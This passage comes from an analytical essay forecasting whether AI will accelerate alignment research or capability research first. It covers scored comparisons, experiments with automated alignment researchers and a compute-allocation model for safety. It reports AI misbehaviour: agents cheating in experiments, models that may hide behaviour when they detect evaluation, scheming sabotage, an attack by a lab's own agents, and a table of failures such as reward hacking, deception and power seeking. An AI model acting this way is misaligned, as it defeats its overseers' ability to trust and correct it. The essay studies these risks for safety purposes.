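| Clear feedback on results | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
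| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Plenty of training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |

An area's overall score is the weighted average of its seven scores. For interpretability, with the factors in the same order as in the table, the calculation is:

(2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 1.0 × 7.62 + 0.5 × 3.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.2 × 4.88) ÷ 8.6 = 5.53

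The weights add up to 8.6. The same calculation gives these scores for all ten areas:

| Capability area | Score | Safety area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that helps models use tools and complete long tasks) | 7.35 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 |
| Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 | AI control | 5.78 |
| Generating and selecting data | 6.22 | Interpretability | 5.53 |
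| Post-training (training after a model has learned to predict text) | 6.21 | Scalable oversight | 4.76 |
| Algorithms for pre-training (the initial training on text) | 5.37 | Alignment theory | 4.04 |
| **Average** | **6.45** | **Average** | **5.21** |

Capability research scores 1.24 points higher than safety research on average, but three of the safety areas score higher than pre-training algorithms, which depend heavily on computing power. The scores predict only the order in which AI will speed up research areas, so capability's lead could be a few months or several years.

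### How much the forecast depends on its assumptions

Capability research's lead almost disappears if feedback gets no weight, with averages of 6.02 for capability and 5.94 for safety. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the claim that safety research is harder to check. Scheming matters much less, since capability still leads by 0.94 points if we ignore it.

Safety would come out ahead if computing power were a big enough obstacle to raise its weight from the researcher's 2.5 to about 5.4. That is possible, but computing power would then count for more than twice as much as feedback.

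The individual scores are less reliable than this arithmetic suggests. The researcher spent only about a week on the forecast and was quite unsure of the scores and the weights. Asking three chatbots probably helped less than asking three independent experts would have, because the chatbots learned from much of the same text.

A commenter argued that capability research would lose some of its clear feedback as models improved. If a model can do tasks that take a week, a developer may have to spend a week testing a new version properly or use a quicker test that might mislead. This would not affect efficiency research, which tries to make a model cheaper while keeping its abilities the same. It would matter less for pre-training, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. If the feedback scores of the other three capability areas fell to safety's average, capability's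 lead would halve to 0.62.

The commenter thought safety researchers would have less of this problem. They could never let an AI system run until it was powerful enough to take over, so they already rely on shorter tests. This is a good reason to expect the gap in feedback to narrow, although a quick test can still be hard to interpret.

Averages also hide differences between the safety areas. If safety requires progress in all of them, the slowest area matters most. Alignment theory has the lowest score of the ten.

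### Why extra labour could help safety more

The best argument that safety research will speed up first is that much of it doesn't have to wait for large training runs. Ten times as many AI researchers can think of ten times as many ways to train a model, but they may not have the chips to try them all. Alignment theory scores 10 for how little computing power it needs, which is hardly any, while pre-training algorithms score 2.12.

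Suppose three projects would each take 100 days without AI, and AI makes the research work ten times faster but doesn't speed up experiments or human checking.

| Project | Research work | Running experiments | Human checking | Total with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40 days | 60 days | 0 days | 64 days | 1.6 times |
| Safety, with a clear test | 80 days | 20 days | 0 days | 28 days | 3.6 times |
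| Safety, without a clear test | 40 days | 20 days | 40 days | 64 days | 1.6 times |

AI speeds up safety research far more than capability research when a computer can check the results. If people need 40 days to check them, that advantage disappears. None of the three projects can go ten times faster, however fast the AI works, unless AI also reduces the time that experiments take. It might do this by designing better experiments, but that would help capability research most, because it spends more time on experiments.

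*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, but also notes that limited computing power could slow the acceleration of AI research. Safety's advantage might not last. Carlsmith notes that if ordinary pre-training turned out to produce scheming models, safety researchers might need to experiment with other kinds, which would take a great deal of computing power.

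### What machine-checked proofs change

Alignment theory came last in the forecast mainly because it scored 1.38 for feedback and 1.50 for reliance on insight. Events in autumn 2026 make both scores look too low for the mathematical part of the field.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that several independent checkers had accepted the proof by the next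 day.

AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. OpenAI formalised its 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours.

Safety researchers have started to use AI agents for mathematics. The alignment organisation Resolution had agents formalise a difficult geometry theorem that is useful for studying how neural networks learn. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. Resolution has since used the results to extend part of its theory of learning, and hopes eventually to use that theory to shape what models learn.

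Raising alignment theory's feedback score to 9 increases its overall score from 4.04 to 6.26. Also raising its insight score to 7.5 brings the overall score to 7.30, almost level with agent scaffolding. But theory is only one of the five safety areas, so safety's average rises only to 5.86. Even if theory scored 10 on every factor, the average would be 6.40, still slightly below capability's. So the proofs are a good reason to expect faster progress in theory, but they don't reverse the forecast.

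### What a formal proof cannot settle

A computer can check that a proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether the theorem means what they intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean reports no error in the false statement, although nobody could prove it.

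A statement that is true but weaker than intended would be more dangerous, because an AI system could prove it. People might also assume that a proof covers more than it does. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader in a hurry could easily have assumed so.

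Experts had already carefully checked the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but safety researchers have no agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI system to be honest or to accept human control. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants to supply such precise definitions, along with methods that provably meet them. Its founders include cryptographers, whose field similarly replaced vague ideas of secrecy with exact ones.

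Every such theorem would also rest on assumptions about the real world. A proof might show that a training method always produces an honest model if the training data meet certain conditions. Researchers would still need experiments and human judgement to decide whether the actual data meet those conditions and whether the definition of honesty covers every kind of deception that matters.

Formal proof still reduces the work people have to do. They have to understand the definitions and assumptions, which may take a few pages, but a computer can check the millions of lines of argument. This partly answers the worry of Bowkis and colleagues about arguments that are too hard for humans to follow. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof by computer within a day, but his 265-page draft explaining it still left thirteen steps to be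 proved. A computer-checked proof without a complete explanation might be enough for a safety guarantee, but not for researchers who want a theory to help them understand AI systems.

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) is more hopeful. AI has become superhuman at some research before it can act independently in the wider world, and Claude worked on the proof for a long time without trying to do anything else. Snider thinks similar systems might therefore automate safety research before they become too dangerous to use. A commenter replied that lasting alignment of a superintelligence might be far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or impossible. The proof is good evidence that AI can solve very hard problems that have a reliable checker, but much weaker evidence that it can solve problems without one.

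### When a gap would be most dangerous

According to one analysis, the safety tax will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as humans would struggle to gain enough power to threaten humanity, so developers could manage with simpler safeguards. By the time AI is far beyond moderate superintelligence, researchers will have had a lot of practice and help from AI, and they may know how to build systems that need little supervision.

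The middle period is also when one field could most easily get ahead of the other, because AI might become superhuman at one while remaining mediocre at the other. Before this period, automation advances at a human pace, so neither field can get far ahead quickly. Afterward, AI can speed up almost any kind of research, and progress depends mainly on where people direct the computing power. Safety could in principle be the field that pulls ahead in the middle period, but capability is more likely to because its measures of success are clearer.

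The claim about a sudden gap is plausible, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics shows how uneven such advances can be. The danger is less certain to fall afterwards, partly because superintelligent systems may not be good at questions nobody can test, such as which outcomes people would regret if they understood them better. One commenter gave a superintelligence only a 30–40% chance of avoiding catastrophic philosophical mistakes by default, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. If that is right, the dangerous period could last much longer.

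### Ways to change the order

Better safety benchmarks could do the most to change the forecast. Raising safety's average feedback score by two points would cut capability's lead from 1.24 to 0.66. Closing the gap would require raising that score from 3.43 to about 7.7, slightly above capability's own score. To improve feedback, researchers could give models known flaws and measure which methods find them, or build simulations in which one AI system attempts sabotage and another tries to catch it.

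A clear benchmark can still measure the wrong thing, and AI researchers would then make fast progress in the wrong direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that success on measurable failures may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. New benchmarks therefore need regular checks against evidence that the AI researchers have not trained on.

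People could also write detailed research proposals for AI agents to carry out, so that the agents need less insight. If this made safety research as easy to automate as capability research in that respect, capability's lead would fall by a little under a third. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggests that some researchers should spend a meaningful part of their time on such proposals. The proposals would be most useful for projects that many agents can work on in parallel, and less useful where each step depends on the last.

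Safety researchers can get early access to new models only if AI companies cooperate. A company could let its safety teams use each new model for a month before its capability teams do. If the model made safety research ten times faster, the safety teams would do ten months' work at the old pace. If it made research only 1.5 times faster, they would do a month and a half's work. The company would give up a month of faster capability research, which it may be unwilling to do when rivals are close behind.

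Safety teams could waste much of that month unless they prepared for it. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* recommends building testing and monitoring systems that they can plug a new model into on the day it is ready. The teams would first have to check that the model was safe to use for this work. Before they rely on other evaluations, they should also develop tests for whether a model can tell it is being evaluated, because a model that can tell may hide its real behaviour.

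Some of these measures could speed up capability research too. A general-purpose AI research agent built for safety would need few changes to work on capability. A proposal for detecting deception, or a benchmark of sabotage attempts, would be much less useful to a capability team. An outside funder who wants safety research to speed up first should therefore usually pay for the proposals and benchmarks, and leave general-purpose agents to the companies already building them.

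## What automated safety researchers have achieved so far

In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research with little human help. The agents outscored human researchers in both, but only on problems that a computer could score. Neither experiment compared how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capability research.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

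Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI system more capable than its supervisors. In the worst case, the strong model becomes only as good as its teacher. Ideally, it learns the intended task despite the teacher's mistakes and does it as well as it can.

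Anthropic measured success as the share of the performance gap that the training recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a strong model that scores 70% after learning from the teacher has recovered half of the gap, or 0.5.

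Two researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each copy could run experiments, submit methods for scoring and share its findings with the others. Anthropic gave each one a vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools, and otherwise let it decide what to do. The copies recovered 0.97 of the gap. Running Claude and training the models cost about $18,000. In the example above, recovering 0.23 of the gap gives a final score of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 gives 79.4%.

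The nine copies of Claude worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher per hour. But each hour of Claude's work cost about $22, including the training, so a safety team could afford far more hours of work from Claude than from people.

The agents developed their methods on chat tasks, and the results carried over only partly to other tasks. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was double the human result. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single trial with a simple scoring method, so it is weak evidence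 that such methods fail on large models. The result fits Anthropic's observation that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

The agents also did much worse when they all started from the same place. They quickly settled on similar ideas, but still recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the people had. Giving the agents a detailed workflow badly hurt their progress. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for poor judgement about which ideas will work. Ideas would then be plentiful, and checking results could become the main limit on alignment research.

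Weak-to-strong supervision is a form of scalable oversight, which probably advances capabilities more than most safety research does. Some of the agents' results might therefore also speed up capability progress.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, one kind at a time.

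For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent shared the result with the others before trying again.

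Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

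The rules also excluded two easy ways to succeed. Agents could not train the small model to imitate Claude or any other stronger model, and the scoring program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
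| Deception | Says things it has reason to know are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
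| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all conversations simulated by Petri, a tool in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour in another. The Petri results are better evidence than the original scores because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

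Several benchmarks seem to have been essential, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one. Some agents in each of Anthropic's two experiments tried to cheat, including in 2.4% of the August attempts, and the researchers excluded those results.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures.

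Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The margin varied a lot. For jailbreaks, Claude closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. For deception, Claude closed 82% and the best human idea closed about 68%.

However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Choosing the best of so many also favours lucky results. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Luck of that size could explain much of the lead on deception, but very little of that on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues themselves treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

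The difference in cost is more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. An entire search by five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the small models. That is less than the $1,200 it would cost for one person to work on a single idea for eight hours.

In another test, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. This suggests that an extra safety researcher would now add little by proposing methods for problems like these, and would do more good by building benchmarks or checking results.

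So far, the agents' main strength is developing ideas that people have already had, and they might not have managed without human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own answers that don't flatter the user. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29%, although this was a single run. When proposals had to be more original, the winning method did much better in the Petri conversations on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

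### A trial on a production model

The most ambitious part of the August study tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally does before release.

Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 datasets. The best dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. That dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data.

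This is more encouraging than the failed attempt to apply the April method to Sonnet 4. In April, the agents developed a method on small models and Anthropic then tried it on a large one. In August, Sonnet 5 could test its ideas directly on the large model. If automated researchers generally need to test on large models, they will be less useful to organisations without access to frontier models.

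The two versions may differ more than their scores of 65% and 72% suggest, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the scores, and the audit covered only ten failures. Anthropic describes the 2,400 examples as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. This comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the production procedure has to prepare a model for many situations outside the audit.

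### How far success on benchmarks carries over

Evidence from Anthropic's models suggests that the kind of training matters a lot. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' results on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

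Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which showed only that some training generalises well.

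There is a risk that automated researchers may find the narrow kind of training first, because it raises scores quickly. Chen and colleagues hid some benchmarks from the agents, which gives some protection against this. The trial on Opus 4.8 gives less, because the agent was optimising for the audit itself. A stronger test would score agents on situations that look nothing like their training data or the benchmarks they can see.

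An improvement may also disappear during later training. AI companies use reinforcement learning extensively on tasks such as coding, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive it. Fixing one problem can make another worse. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change, but it can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. The Opus 4.8 trial therefore dealt with all ten failures together and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse.

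Other failures have no benchmark because they are too rare or have only just appeared in the newest models. Chen and colleagues suggest building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. They also suggest training models to predict the next generation's failures from the history of earlier generations.

Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has been working for days. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days when each method takes half an hour of training. If each method instead needed a two-day test, and each agent could run only one test at a time, the same search would take 60 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get, although very long tasks would slow down capability tests too.

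These experiments are therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up safety research with a clear test, and weak evidence about fuzzy tasks.

### AI's share of research as a whole

OpenAI and Anthropic have also measured how much AI contributes to their research as a whole. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

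The success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the increase since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. In a September report, OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

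These success rates do not separate safety research from capability research. The September report sorts research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A study of deception and an attempt to make training cheaper would both go through these phases. Watching training runs can help either field, since it may reveal a software bug or a model that is starting to misbehave.

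OpenAI's measure of its researchers' effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any area it tracks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the July attack on Hugging Face by its own agents. This is good evidence that OpenAI put more effort into safety, but it doesn't show how much AI helped.

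Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August has the same limitation. The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did.

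The ratings follow an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. Claude did not reach the top level on any task. At the level below, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work. Claude models did the rating, so a shared tendency to overestimate AI's role would affect the whole index.

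The 26% average could hide a large difference between the fields. If a tenth of the tasks are safety research, the average would fit Claude leading 28% of the capability tasks and 8% of the safety tasks, or 24% of the capability tasks and 44% of the safety tasks.

The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speed-up in research. If Claude finished the 26% of work it leads instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people need time to supervise it.

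In an outside assessment in October, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't use it to tell whether safety research is speeding up as much as the rest of Anthropic's AI research.

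### The missing comparison

To find out which field AI helps more, researchers would have to measure its effect on similar tasks in both. A lab could collect safety and capability tasks that need about the same amount of human work and computing power, then decide at random whether people do each task with or without AI agents. Without random assignment, researchers would give AI the tasks that suit it. Experts who don't know how each result was produced would then judge whether it was correct.

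The experiment should measure the time until somebody has checked the result. Otherwise, it would overstate how much AI helps in whichever field needs more human checking.

Such an experiment would need about 730 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a twofold speed-up in one field and a 1.5-fold speed-up in the other, if the time that similar tasks take typically varies by a factor of two. That is too many for a small research group, but Anthropic's 15,000 tasks from one month suggest that a frontier lab could run the experiment.

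The companies could learn something sooner, and with little effort, by labelling the data they already have. OpenAI has success rates for its agents and already classifies researchers' work by area, so it could report how often agents succeed at safety tasks. Anthropic could do the same with its 378 categories. The results would be better than guesses but less reliable than a randomised experiment, since researchers in the two fields may give agents tasks of different difficulty.

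One reason not to wait is that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It adds that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Another reason is that METR is finding the relevant abilities of public models harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

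In March 2026, researchers proposed metrics that companies and outside organisations could track. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. A rising share might mean that AI is replacing human labour, though it could also mean that experiments are getting larger. Another is the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert human oversight, which would show whether labs can trust the agents doing the research.

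A third metric, how researchers divide their time, would be the most useful for comparing the two fields. If safety researchers spend a growing share of their time checking AI output while capability researchers do not, a lack of reliable tests is probably holding safety back. If both spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, a shortage of computing power is the more likely obstacle.

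## What moving computing power into safety would buy

If safety research is short of computing power, a lab can give it chips now used for something else. Suppose a lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and the pace of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power capability research uses. Moving 5 percentage points from capability to safety doubles safety's share. Capability research keeps 90% of its computing power, so capability progress continues at √0.9, or about 95%, of its old pace.

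### Why doubling the input need not double progress

Some safety research uses very little computing power. Staff can learn a lot, for example, by studying models that customers already use. Adding computing power also has diminishing returns, as adding researchers does.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, allows for both effects. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

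speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% makes learning only 21% faster, and quadrupling it makes learning 50% faster.

A shortage of researchers could limit the gain too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, doubling computing power alone speeds up progress by 37%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. The formula describes AI software in general, so the figures for safety may differ. A lab can ease a shortage of labour by using computing power to run AI researchers.

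### How Gan's model works

Gan imagines a regulator who divides one lab's computing power during a takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, with the 50/5/45 split. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, and by the end its models make capability research ten times as productive.

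The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger combines state risk, which builds up each month, with step risk, which comes with each advance in capability. Gan makes the two equal at full speed. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

danger per month = (danger of a month at this level + danger per step × steps per month) × e^(−knowledge)

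Each extra 0.69 of knowledge halves all later danger. With 5% of its computing power in safety, the lab adds about 0.086 a month and so halves the danger in about eight months. With 10%, it takes a little under seven. Adding up the danger over the whole takeoff gives the overall risk:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total danger)

The regulator tries to minimise this chance within two limits. First, customers can lose only a set share of the services they would have received during the takeoff, which in the main case is 11.5%, or about two months' worth. Second, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

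Under Gan's formulas, moving the 5 points in the opening example from capability research to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63% and makes the takeoff about 18 days longer. Taking them from customers instead lowers the chance to about 65%, with no delay.

### Taking computing power from customers or from capability research

Taking computing power for safety from capability research reduces danger more than taking it from customer services, because slower capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives. For a lab with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 14.8% in safety and 35.2% in customer services, Gan finds that moving one more percentage point into safety reduces danger 25% more if it comes from capability research. Slower progress also means more months of exposure to each model,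 but the added exposure outweighs the benefit only if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

But slower capability research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when the takeoff ends. If customers can use all of those chips, their share of computing power will jump from 45% to 95%, so a delay loses them a lot of service. Taking computing power from customers during the takeoff then reduces danger about a third more per unit of service lost than taking it from capability research. If customers can use none of the released chips, their share stays at 45%, and taking computing power from capability research is better by a similar margin. The two options are equal when customers' share after the takeoff is 63.5%, and taking from customers is better above that.

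The table shows how this break-even share changes with Gan's assumptions. Where the share is above 95%, capability research is cheaper even if customers can use every released chip.

| Assumption | Break-even share | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% | Depends on customers' use of released chips |
| The takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed | 60.9% | Depends on customers' use of released chips |
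| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability's pace is proportional to its computing power | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power | 116.0% | Capability research |
| The value of extra customer services diminishes faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
| The value of extra customer services diminishes more slowly | 42.9% | Customers |

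The last two rows replace the square root in the value of customer services with powers of ¼ and ¾. Gan describes the power as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate, yet it changes the break-even share more than anything else in the table. The starting chance of catastrophe doesn't affect the break-even share.

For Anthropic, Gan's rule favours taking computing power from capability research. The rule does so whenever that research's share is above 64%. The company's accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. However, the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work. If these took up more than about 9 percentage points, the conclusion would again depend on what customers could do with the released chips.

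A larger sacrifice by customers also favours cutting capability research, because each further chip they lose is worth more to them. These are the lowest chances of catastrophe that Gan found, starting from 75%:

| Customer services lost | Only customers give up computing power | Capability research may give some up too, and customers can use all released chips | Capability research may give some up too, and customers can use none of them |
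|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With a small budget, it hardly matters whether the regulator may cut capability research. With a large one, it matters a lot.

### Why it helps to spend early

When the extra computing power comes from customers, its timing matters. Giving safety a constant 14.8% of the lab's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If the lab instead gives safety more at the start and less later, with the same loss to customers, the chance falls to 51%. Safety's share then starts at more than a third and is back to 5% by the halfway point in capability.

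Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that follows. Moving computing power into safety early also takes less away from customers, because the lab then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

"Early" refers to capability more than to the calendar. In Gan's scenario, progress accelerates so much that the lab takes about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The advice therefore amounts to doing the extra safety work before those last three months.

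This depends on the assumption that safety research doesn't become more productive as models improve, even though capability research becomes ten times as productive. Gan calculates that the advice would reverse if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff. That is possible if AI automates safety research well. Waiting for AIs that are better at research might then be worth more than starting early.

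### How much of the fall in risk Gan assumes

The fall from 75% to 51% is the result of a scenario, not a forecast. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach reduces it to 14%. It removes about half of the total danger in both cases because Gan assumes that safety knowledge is equally effective in each.

The 75% comes from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from a forecasting organisation. The example also supposes that good regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues, and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. Gan therefore assumes much of the benefit of extra safety work. The best plan paid for by customers would leave the risk at 51% if the pause reduced it to 40%,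 58% if the pause reduced it only to 50%, and 43% if the pause reduced it to 30%.

If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed and the underlying danger stays the same, full speed carries a 97.9% risk, and nearly tripling safety's share reduces it only to 96.8%. Gan's main case also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If it continues afterwards, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 99.98% to 99.25%. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to support safety research than for predicting how much risk a given amount of computing power would remove.

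### When safety work also advances capability

Gan tests capability spillover by assuming that a chip used for safety advances capability 20% as much as a chip used for capability research. This is twice the 10% that one safety researcher guessed in the debate about accidental spillover. Taking computing power from customers to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.5% would then speed up capability by about 2%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 58.7% instead of 58.1%.

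Spillover matters more for how much safety work fits within the regulator's budget. Faster capability progress gives customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lose. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use this saving for more safety work. Gan finds that not knowing could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 points higher than necessary in the main case. Without spillover, uncertainty about how well safety research works adds at most 0.15 points at the same budget.

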